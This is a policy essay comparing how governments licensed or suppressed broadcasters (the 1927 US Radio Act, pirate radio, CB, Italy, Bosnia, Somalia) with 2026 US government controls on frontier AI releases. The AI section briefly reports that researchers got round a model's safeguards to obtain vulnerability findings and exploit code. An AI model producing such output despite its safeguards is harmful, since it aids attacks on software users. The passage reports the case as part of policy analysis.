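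Congress acted before anyone could find out. On 8 December 1926, three weeks after the order, it passed a joint resolution that limited the length of licences and required broadcasters to waive any claim to own their wavelengths.

### What the Radio Act of 1927 supplied

In 1926 the House had passed a radio bill that put the Secretary of Commerce in charge, and the Senate had passed one that created a new commission instead. The compromise, which became law on 23 February 1927, set up a five-member Federal Radio Commission. Most of its powers were supposed to pass to the Secretary after one year, but they never did.

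The new Act gave the commission powers that the old one had not provided. The commission could refuse a licence if granting it would not serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and it could set each station's wavelength, power and hours. Licences lasted three years at most and did not give the holder ownership of the wavelength. An applicant who was refused could appeal to a court. Operating without a licence could now bring a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison, though Congress suspended these penalties for the first sixty days to give stations time to apply.

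Henry Bellows, one of the commissioners, told an audience in April 1927 that the commission would have to tell some people that they could broadcast and others that "there is no room for you". He called this "a rather appalling responsibility". The commission had the power to refuse applicants, which Hoover had needed for five years.

The new licensor had legal authority but hardly any resources to exercise it. It began work in rooms borrowed from Hoover's department, with a small office staff and very little money. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) recorded in its second report that two of the five commissioners had died and another had resigned by the end of November 1927. It also recorded that for several months afterwards the Senate had confirmed only one of the serving members. The commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until that August.

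Even so, the commission quickly did several things that Hoover could not. It removed all 41 American stations from the Canadian wavelengths by issuing temporary permits that excluded those wavelengths, and it moved the 129 stations in the gaps back to regular channels in the same way. In June 1927 it gave nearly every station a new assignment, on a licence of only 60 days. Most broadcasters accepted this, although a few went to court. WJAZ, the station that had defeated Hoover, asked for a better frequency at the commission's first individual hearing, and the commission refused.

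The most likely reason for the change is that stations now faced penalties for disobeying and again had something to gain from obeying. In 1926, a station that left its assigned wavelength risked nothing. A year later, it risked prison, or at least being refused its next licence, which it would need within a few months. A station that kept to its wavelength could also now expect its neighbours to do the same.

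### General Order 32

When the commission announced the June 1927 assignments, it admitted that no arrangement of stations within the existing band could end interference unless at least 400 of them stopped broadcasting. It had reduced interference inside big cities, but distant stations that shared a wavelength still ruined reception in the countryside.

For more than a year the commission did not use its power to refuse on anything like that scale. There were 698 licensed stations on 1 July 1927 and still about 696 a year later, because new stations replaced most of those that closed. The Act had no provision for buying stations out, and the commissioners feared that a court would find they had used arbitrary power. They preferred to encourage stations to merge, share time or give up.

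In March 1928 Congress made it harder for the commission to delay. The Davis amendment required it to divide licences, wavelengths, power and hours equally among five regions of the country. The commission could not work out each region's share without knowing how many stations would remain. In General Order 32 it therefore listed 164 stations whose records made it doubt they deserved a new licence, and required each to show that its survival would serve the public. More than half were in the crowded Midwest.

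The order put the burden of proof on the station. Under the 1912 Act, Hoover had to issue a licence unless the applicant was unqualified, but now a station that said nothing would lose its place on the air. The hearings began on 9 July 1928 and lasted two weeks. The commissioners worked in two groups, often late into the evening, and announced their decisions in August.

| Outcome | Stations |
|---|---|
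| No adverse action | 81 |
| Substantial cut in power | 12 |
| Probation | 4 |
| Survived by merging with another station | 5 |
| Closed because the station did not defend itself | 32 |
| Closed by the commission's decision | 26 |
| Closed because the station gave up its licence | 4 |

The commission closed 62 stations in all, but it had to rule against only 26 of them on the evidence. The other 36 gave up or failed to defend themselves. A licensor with few staff can handle many cases if it rules against applicants who don't respond, although this probably also removes some small stations that can't afford a lawyer or a trip to Washington.

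The closures came to about 9 per cent of the country's stations, far fewer than the 400 that the commission had said were surplus. By the time of the commission's report in October, only one of the closed stations had used the appeal that the Act provided, and two others had gone to other courts. The commission's authority also held up better than Hoover's had. When the government later asked for an injunction to stop a company from running station WOK without a licence, Radio Broadcast reported that Judge Wilkerson granted it. He had ruled against the government in the Zenith case, but the two rulings were not necessarily inconsistent, because Congress had since written the power into the law.

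### The dispute over the lesson

The Supreme Court gave the best-known account of these events in 1943, when it upheld rules that restricted the radio networks. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that only a limited number of stations can operate without interfering with one another, and that radio had needed regulation as much as the car had needed traffic control. On this account, radio broke down in 1926 because nobody could refuse a licence.

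The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article. He pointed out that land, labour and capital are also scarce, yet no commission decides who may have them. If one person used a field for wheat while another parked cars on it, the result would be chaos too, and the usual remedy is to decide who owns the field. Coase thought the government should define rights to use frequencies, sell them and let the owners trade. A station suffering interference from another could then pay that station to reduce its power, or buy it out. He believed that the trouble in 1926 arose because nobody had a defined right to a frequency, and that Congress chose regulation because it misunderstood the problem.

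Thomas Hazlett, another economist, accepted Coase's policy but disputed his history. According to Moss and Fein, Hazlett argued in 1990 that Congress understood how property rights in radio would work, because the Oak Leaves case had just demonstrated this, and deliberately rejected them. In his account, politicians protected established broadcasters from newcomers and gained influence over broadcasters in return. Hazlett (1995) adds that a first-come rule was initially the efficient way to allocate frequencies, and that the 1927 Act ended this "homesteading era".

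Hazlett also suspected that Hoover had allowed the chaos to force Congress to act. Hoover did not appeal against the Zenith ruling or try to organise voluntary cooperation, and he had wanted a new law for years. Hazlett may be right, but the evidence is weak. The Zenith and Intercity rulings conflicted, so it was reasonable to ask the Attorney General which one to follow. The Cabinet's personal appeals over the Canadian wavelengths also suggest that the administration tried persuasion at least once, without success.

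Moss and Fein cite Charlotte Twight's finding that Congress was moving towards a new law months before Oak Leaves. In January 1926 Senator Robert Howell was already promoting a bill to rule out private claims to the airwaves. This timing also weakens Hazlett's claim that Congress acted in response to the court. But Howell's bill supports Hazlett's more important point against Coase, because it shows that lawmakers knew about property rights and did not want them.

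Moss and Fein argue instead that lawmakers feared political monopoly. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House in 1926 that anyone could start another newspaper, but that if a trust bought up the limited number of powerful radio stations, the public could not set up others. A free market in frequencies might therefore cure the interference but leave a few companies in control of what the country heard. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes, which would be economically efficient but intolerable in a democracy. They also point out that the 1927 Act barred foreigners from holding broadcasting licences, a rule that did not benefit established stations, since it reduced the number of people who could buy them.

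That last point is fairly weak, since a station could easily accept fewer foreign buyers in return for protection from every new competitor. The speeches are better evidence, because so many lawmakers expressed the same fear over several years. Moss and Fein admit that the speeches could have hidden more selfish motives, though they doubt it. Whatever the motives, the Act did not prevent concentration. According to the Federal Judicial Center, 341 of the 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks by the end of 1938, and network stations used 97 per cent of night-time broadcasting power. This broadly fits Hazlett's theory, but it could also have happened because honest regulators preferred large stations with general programmes.

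The United States eventually tried Coase's proposal. In 1994 the Federal Communications Commission, the successor of the body that Congress had set up in 1927, began to auction licences for wireless services. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 of them for $52.6 billion (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*). At first the auctions did not cover radio and television licences.

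None of these writers recommends the situation in late 1926, when nobody could say who was entitled to a wavelength. Hazlett's first-come rule needed courts that broadcasters would obey, and Coase's auctions needed a government to define what it was selling and stop others from using it. Hazlett and Coase disagree with the defenders of the 1927 Act about whether the same authority should also judge which broadcasters deserve to be on the air.

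## Broadcasters without a licence and how states dealt with them

Congress created the power to refuse a licence for American radio in 1927, but such a power does not by itself stop people from broadcasting without one. Unlicensed stations, usually called pirates, have since appeared in many countries. Governments have responded in very different ways, some of which needed much less central authority than others.

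### Fining pirates in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has undisputed legal power over American radio. Its agents can also find pirate stations, because anyone can trace the signal a station must send out to reach listeners. Even so, a 2016 engineering survey for New York's broadcasters found 76 unlicensed stations in the Bronx, Brooklyn and two cities in New Jersey, according to the trade publication Radio World. Brooklyn alone had 29, up 58 per cent from a year earlier. The true total could exceed 100, according to the survey.

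Congress responded in January 2020 with the PIRATE Act, which raised the maximum fine for a pirate broadcaster from about $151,000 to $2 million. Adjusted for inflation, the limits are now $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total, according to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The Act also requires yearly sweeps of the five areas with the most pirates, and lets the FCC penalise landlords who knowingly let a pirate stay. But the Act provided no funding, and the FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress 2022* (2022) put the cost of carrying it out at $11 million. By January 2026 the agency had hired six people for the work, none of them in the previous financial year.

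In that year, which ended in September 2025, the FCC's enforcement came to this:

| Action | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines proposed | 10 | $750,322 |
| Fines imposed | 6 | $3,551,097 |
| Settlements | 3 | $26,000 agreed |
| Warnings to landlords | 28 | none |

The FCC has not said it collected any pirate fines except through settlements, according to Radio World's *FCC Updates Congress on Pirate Enforcement*. The $26,000 is less than 1 per cent of the fines imposed that year. Between January 2021 and December 2024, the agency imposed about $5.5 million in fines and had not reported whether it collected any of that money, according to Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year*.

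About two-thirds of the 2025 total was a single fine on Fabrice Polynice, who had run a station called Radio Touche Douce in the Miami area since at least 2012. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Fabrice Polynice* (2025), US marshals seized the station's equipment in 2012, and the FCC fined him in 2013 and 2018, but he paid nothing and went back on the air. The agency applied the highest daily rate to 22 days of broadcasting in early 2023, which came to $2,630,210, then cut the fine to $2,391,097, the legal maximum at the time. Polynice did not dispute the facts but said he could not pay. The FCC conceded that his tax returns, taken alone, might support a smaller fine, but it refused to reduce the amount, reasoning that leniency after repeated unpaid penalties would encourage other pirates.

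That reasoning is understandable, but a broadcaster who has ignored small fines and cannot afford a large one has little reason to care about its size. Before the Act passed, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) predicted that any additional penalties the government collected would be "insignificant".

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines because the fines are not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Someone who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which is free to disregard the FCC's findings. The department has five years to sue. Meanwhile no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the person in its other proceedings. The ruling probably matters more to large telephone companies, which used to pay first and appeal afterwards, than to pirate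 broadcasters who never paid.

The FCC has continued to fine unlicensed broadcasters. A month after the ruling, it imposed a $40,000 fine in a Waterbury, Connecticut, case, *In the Matter of Efrain Gonzalez* (2026). In October it affirmed three more fines, totalling $60,000, on operators in New York and Massachusetts. Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026) called collecting them "the open question".

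It is unclear whether any of this has reduced the number of pirates. No survey seems to have followed the one from 2016, and the New York State Broadcasters Association's *FCC Issues PIRATE Act Report* asked the FCC for a comparison based on the stations its sweeps find. The agency's published figures mostly count its own actions. Its warnings to landlords fell from 45 in the 2023 financial year to 41 and then 28 in the next two, which could mean there were fewer pirates or the FCC was searching less. The FCC also says pirates often stop broadcasting for a while and then return.

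In a city where the FM band is full, a small operator usually cannot get a licence without buying an existing station, so the choice is between broadcasting illegally and not broadcasting. Seizing a transmitter makes piracy more expensive but does not always stop it. In 2016, marshals seized the equipment of Luis Angel Ayora, a New York pirate, after he failed to pay a $20,000 fine. The FCC was fining him again in 2023, Radio World reported.

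Landlords are a more promising target because they own buildings that the government can reach and earn little from one tenant with an aerial on the roof. The FCC has not published figures on how often its letters to landlords take a station off the air permanently.

The rule has done little harm to lawful speech. It applies to any unlicensed station, whatever it broadcasts, and a pirate can drown out licensed stations, including their emergency alerts. Some listeners, particularly in immigrant communities, do lose programmes that no licensed station offers. But the American experience suggests that fines work only on people who have something the government can take and who could have got a licence.

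### Cutting off the ships

Britain could not use ordinary fines against the pirate radio stations of the 1960s. The Post Office controlled radio licensing and had licensed only the BBC, which played a couple of pop music programmes a week, according to *Shutting down pop stations*, an article from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank hostile to the BBC's monopoly. From 1964, stations such as Radio Caroline and Radio London met the demand for pop from ships anchored outside British waters, and others used abandoned wartime forts in the Thames estuary. The government could refuse these stations a licence, but its authority over foreign ships ended a few miles offshore.

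The offshore stations, however, relied on money and supplies from land. The UK Parliament's *Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* banned broadcasting from ships and structures in British waters and also targeted support from shore. It made it an offence to supply or repair a broadcasting ship, carry goods or people to it, provide material for its programmes or advertise on it. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. British subjects who worked on the ships also committed an offence, even on the high seas.

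The Act took effect on 14 August 1967. By the end of that day every offshore station except Radio Caroline had closed, and no one had needed to board a ship. Most of the owners depended on British advertisers, respectable companies that would not risk prosecution to sell soap or cigarettes. Caroline moved its offices and supply line to the Netherlands, where helping it was still legal. It lasted until March 1968, when a Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them away over unpaid bills.

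Caroline's move shows the method's weakness, which is that a ship cut off from supplies in one country can buy them in another. European governments had foreseen this, and an agreement drawn up at Strasbourg in 1965 committed those that joined to punish help for offshore stations. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, passed the *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968*, but the Dutch did not act until 1974. Caroline came back in the 1970s and broadcast on and off until about 1990, when Parliament gave British officials wider powers to board ships. The Isle of Man posed the same problem when its parliament refused to pass a matching law. Britain could not overrule the Netherlands, but it used a power in the 1967 Act to extend the ban to the island.

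Unlicensed offshore broadcasting therefore fell sharply and quickly, though not permanently. Britain restricted speech more than the United States did, because the Act covered otherwise lawful activities, such as writing a script for a pirate station or advertising on one. A newspaper could commit an offence by printing a pirate station's programme times. Six weeks after the Act took effect, the BBC opened its own pop station, Radio 1, and hired several former pirate presenters. But licensed commercial radio did not reach the British mainland until 1973, years after the government had suppressed the pirate stations.

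The Act worked because the stations depended on people under Parliament's jurisdiction. A station that needed no advertising and was funded by a few private supporters would have been much harder to shut down this way. The same would be true of an AI developer that no longer needed its chip and cloud suppliers.

### Dropping the requirement: Citizens Band

American officials dealt with another group of unlicensed users, those on Citizens Band (CB) radio, by abolishing the licence. CB is a short-range, two-way voice service rather than broadcasting, but it is a useful case because so many people ignored the law. CB users share a small set of channels and are supposed to take turns, whereas an ordinary broadcaster needs a channel of its own.

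In the 1970s truck drivers and then the general public took up citizens band (CB) radio faster than the FCC could license them. The congressional auditor, GAO, reported that the number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, a net gain of roughly 15,000 a week. These licences covered almost six million transmitters. Tests showed that many more people were using CB without a licence, but estimates of how many varied widely.

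The FCC's own delays caused some of the law-breaking. Quello, one of its commissioners, admitted in 1976 that long waits for a licence had often led people to start transmitting without one. The agency introduced an interim procedure that let people who bought a radio use it legally almost at once. This solved the delay but left the licence with very little purpose, because the FCC was not judging applicants before they went on the air.

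In September 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to stop requiring individual CB licences, and the agency did so the following April. The number of people using CB illegally without a licence fell to almost nothing because most of them no longer needed one, so the drop is not evidence that they behaved any better on the air.

The FCC still has rules for how people may use CB, including a normal power limit of four watts, and its lawyers treat everyone who uses CB as licensed by rule. When John Hays boosted his signal with an illegal amplifier, the FCC treated him as having no licence and fined him $15,000, according to CommLawBlog. The FCC also excludes anyone who is under one of its cease-and-desist orders. The licence has thus become a general permission that covers nearly everybody. The FCC no longer approves users in advance, but it keeps some power to remove people who misuse CB.

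Dropping the licence did not restrict lawful speech, and it freed the FCC from processing millions of forms. The choice was sensible because the licence had served little purpose. Applicants did not have to prove much to get one, and refusing some of them would not have given the others a clear channel. A single bad user could annoy the neighbourhood but seldom did lasting harm. Where a licensor does need to examine applicants beforehand, as with a new drug, dropping the licence would also remove the examination. Widespread disobedience is a reason to ask whether a licence is worth having, but it does not show that the danger the licence was meant to address has gone away.

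### Italy legalises first

The United States deliberately ended licensing for citizens band (CB) radio. In Italy, a court removed the legal barrier to private broadcasting, and Parliament took 14 years to replace it with a full licensing system.

Italy's state broadcaster, RAI, had a monopoly, but private stations began to challenge it in the 1970s. In July 1976 the Constitutional Court ruled that the monopoly could not lawfully cover local broadcasting. It reasoned that there might be too few frequencies for competing national networks, but there were enough for many local stations. The judges expected Parliament to write a law for authorising these stations and preventing interference between them, but Parliament did not agree on one until 1990.

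Private operators put thousands of radio stations and hundreds of television stations on the air before any official had a working system for choosing between them. Judges often protected whoever had used a frequency first, as the Illinois court had in the Oak Leaves case, but that rule gave no basis for deciding how many stations one person should own.

The entrepreneur Silvio Berlusconi got round the remaining ban on private national television by having stations across the country play the same taped programmes at the same time. Each station was formally local, but viewers everywhere saw a national channel. In October 1984 magistrates in several cities ordered his stations to stop. Many viewers were furious, and within days the prime minister, Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi, issued a decree that put the channels back on the air. Parliament rejected that decree but approved a second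 one early in 1985.

The licensing law finally came in 1990 and let one owner hold up to three national channels, the number Berlusconi already had. In 1994, during Berlusconi's first term as prime minister, the Constitutional Court ruled that this limit was too generous, but he kept all three channels.

Centro Europa 7, a newcomer, won a licence for a national television channel in 1999, but the authorities did not give it any frequencies for about ten years. Existing channels, some of which had broadcast for years without a licence, continued to occupy the available frequencies. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated the company's freedom of expression and awarded it €10 million.

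Legalising first was very good for speech at the start, probably better than any other response described here, because Italians went from one broadcaster to a huge choice. Unlicensed operation did not meaningfully fall, since the law no longer clearly defined who needed permission. The 14-year delay also let one company become so popular and well connected that the eventual licensor had little hope of refusing it. Letting people start before the rules are ready can work if the government sets a date for the rules and keeps to it, or if nobody can grow very large in the meantime, but Italy met neither condition.

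### A licensor from outside: Bosnia and Somalia

In Bosnia in the late 1990s, too many authorities claimed to be in charge. The war of 1992 to 1995 had left the country divided into two largely self-governing parts, and one authority might not recognise a permit issued by another. The country had more than 200 radio and television stations for fewer than four million people. Each of the three main nationalist parties had broadcasters that served its own side, and some stations had helped to stir up hatred during the war.

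The peace agreement put an international official, the High Representative, in charge of carrying out its civilian terms. In December 1997 the governments that oversaw the peace endorsed his power to impose decisions when local politicians would not agree. He used it in June 1998 to create the Independent Media Commission, which could license every broadcaster in the country. The commission gave existing stations temporary licences and then made them qualify for longer ones. Its code banned incitement to violence, and it could warn, fine, suspend or close a station that broke its rules.

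Unlike most regulators, the commission also had the backing of NATO-led soldiers, who were stationed across the country. They had seized transmitters used by Bosnian Serb television in October 1997, before the commission existed. In early 2000 they helped the commission close Erotel, which had been relaying television from neighbouring Croatia without permission. Because every station knew the commission could use force, it did not need to do so often.

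The fall in unlicensed broadcasting is hard to measure exactly because there had been no general agreement on which stations were licensed. But most stations entered the new system, and rival local authorities could no longer issue the only permits that mattered. The system continued after its founders gave up direct control. In 2001 the commission merged with the telecommunications regulator to form the Communications Regulatory Agency, which later became a normal Bosnian institution.

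The drawback was that a body created by foreigners, and not answerable to Bosnian voters, could punish broadcasters for what they said. American press-freedom groups objected to this before the commission started work. Their objection was serious, because the same powers that stop incitement can also silence awkward journalism, and in the early years stations had few independent places to appeal a decision. Whether the arrangement was worth it depends largely on how likely one thinks the old broadcasters were to help restart the fighting.

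For many years after Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, nobody could issue a broadcasting licence that the whole country would recognise. Armed factions ran their own stations, and from 1999 independent companies such as HornAfrik in Mogadishu also broadcast. Radio continued without a national licensor, and some of it was lively and popular.

Broadcasters were still not free, because several armed groups imposed their own rules and allowed no form of appeal. In April 2010 the Islamist group Hizbul Islam ordered stations in Mogadishu to stop playing music. Most obeyed, and some replaced their jingles with recordings of gunfire or animal noises. The weak national government then threatened to close stations for obeying. Station managers could therefore be punished whether or not they played music, because rival authorities each claimed the final say. Broadcasters could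 also be killed for defiance. A bomb killed Ali Iman Sharmarke, one of HornAfrik's founders, in 2007.

Foreign soldiers alone would probably not have made broadcast licensing work in Somalia as it did in Bosnia. In June 1993 United Nations troops inspected a weapons store at the Mogadishu radio station controlled by Mohamed Farah Aidid, a faction leader. His supporters believed that the UN meant to silence the station, and fighters killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers that day. The UN had soldiers in Mogadishu but no peace settlement that the main factions accepted. In Bosnia the leaders of the warring sides had signed a settlement more than two years before the licensing commission opened, and they stood to lose foreign aid and their posts if they openly fought its decisions.

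## Government permission without a licensing law: the United States in 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to get permission before releasing a model. Yet in the summer of 2026, two leading frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld models from the public until the federal government agreed to wider access. Critics called this de facto licensing. A de facto licence is government permission that developers treat as necessary even though no statute requires it. It goes beyond ordinary consultation because the developer waits for an answer, the government can refuse, and the developer expects harmful consequences if it goes ahead anyway.

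### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had begun to talk publicly of an "FDA for AI". President Trump called off signing a first executive order in May because he did not want to slow innovation, and signed a revised one on 2 June.

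The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test, whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may be weeks before public release, although press reports usually place them before public release. The May draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

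The order also contains a promise that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But the promise covers only that section, and a later clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise.

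### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners in cyber defence. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to the company. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026), he required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

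The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick gave no specific reasons. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same code. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed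 to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although the filter also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its future models.

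### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners who might misuse them. His letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. He cited a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

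Both powers depend on an export. When someone in Toronto queries Fable, the model stays on a server and the user receives only an answer. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

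The government has a separate theory for foreigners inside the country, under which showing them controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to their home country. This requires a "release" of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that an ordinary user receives one, because the user never sees the model's parameters or source code.

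The essay suggests that Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But export rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

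The restriction was also much wider than the danger Lutnick cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but his letter applied to nearly every foreigner in the world. These objections make the order look legally weak, though judges are often reluctant to question the government's judgment on national security.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, filed a suit on 23 June asking a judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, records that the case ended after foreign users got their access back. The government therefore kept its power and can use the same kind of letter again.

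### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI, by contrast, never received an order. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), they made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. This resembles an all-approvals rule, but without a published list of whose approval counted.

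On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI presented the preview as the best route to a wide release but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

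OpenAI's case fits the definition of a de facto licence better than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI postponed its launch and waited for an answer after receiving only a request. Anthropic faced a formal licence requirement, though one with a doubtful legal basis.

It is harder to establish that OpenAI complied out of fear, because it may have shared the government's concern or valued good relations with it. But the request came while Anthropic's two best models were switched off, so OpenAI may also have feared a similar shutdown. A shutdown is much worse than a delay because it cuts off customers who already rely on the model, and nobody knew in June how long Anthropic's would last. OpenAI waited at least 12 days for approval, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18. Even if a day of each did the same harm, complying would be the better choice if the chance of a shutdown was above two-thirds.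 If a developer expected a shutdown to do ten times as much harm as the wait, a 10 per cent chance of one would be enough to make it comply.

### A framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report drawing on Axios, adds that only developers and researchers who need the coverage criteria will receive them. An official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

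Secrecy is awkward for companies the government has not briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that such a company might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what it was joining.

The framework was still unpublished in September, when Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review and found the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Other developers may have submitted models without announcing it. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI needed the government's approval to release Astra, or whether officials have asked any other developer to hold a model back.

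### The argument that this is licensing

In August, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. The think tank regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which would make the later cooperation voluntary in name only.

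A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

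The government also has a serious security argument. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the government waited for an attack before acting, it would be too late. Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal reasoning, accepts that the reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a law passed by Congress.

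It is less clear that the particular fault in Fable justified an emergency. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter.

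Kessler also gave the best evidence that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. At the same hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies that ignored the June order's process now knew this (S&P Global, 2026). A sensible company will treat participation as compulsory when the official who sends the letters links them to non-participation.

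The Center for American Progress is therefore largely right about GPT-5.6, but its claim about the whole industry goes further than the evidence. The known cases involve only two companies and one danger, cyberattacks, and they concern who may use a finished model. There are no reports of officials requiring a developer to get permission to train one.

### What this permission lacks

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a list of 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what criteria would restore public access, who in the administration decides, and whether officials had tested every developer's models against the same standard. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually find the answers to such questions in a statute or regulation.

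There is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the standard secret. A published cyber test might give attackers ideas, and developers might train a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could describe the rest of the process without revealing anything about the test, including the time limits, whose approval counts and the developer's right to hear the reasons for a refusal.

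The procedure in June also made it easier to impose a restriction than to escape one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications alongside Commerce, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. Commerce could therefore stop Anthropic's models on its own, while restarting them would ordinarily require a licence application reviewed by all four departments. The House members also asked whether Lutnick had followed the law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before he treated the models as an emerging technology.

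Informal requests are also hard to appeal. Anthropic could have challenged its written order in court, but OpenAI had received only a request, so it would have struggled to show a judge any decision to overturn.

Without published rules, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples in which the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but denies it to the Democrats, or holds up a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. The Center has some grounds for suspicion, because the Department of Defense was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". Officials could also use a secret process to pressure companies over what their models say.

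Uncertainty costs developers money even if officials behave well. *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, observes that training is extremely expensive and that developers earn much of their return soon after release. An unplanned delay therefore cuts into their most profitable weeks. It also keeps the best tools from most of the people who defend computer systems.

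### Ball's alternative and the White House accord

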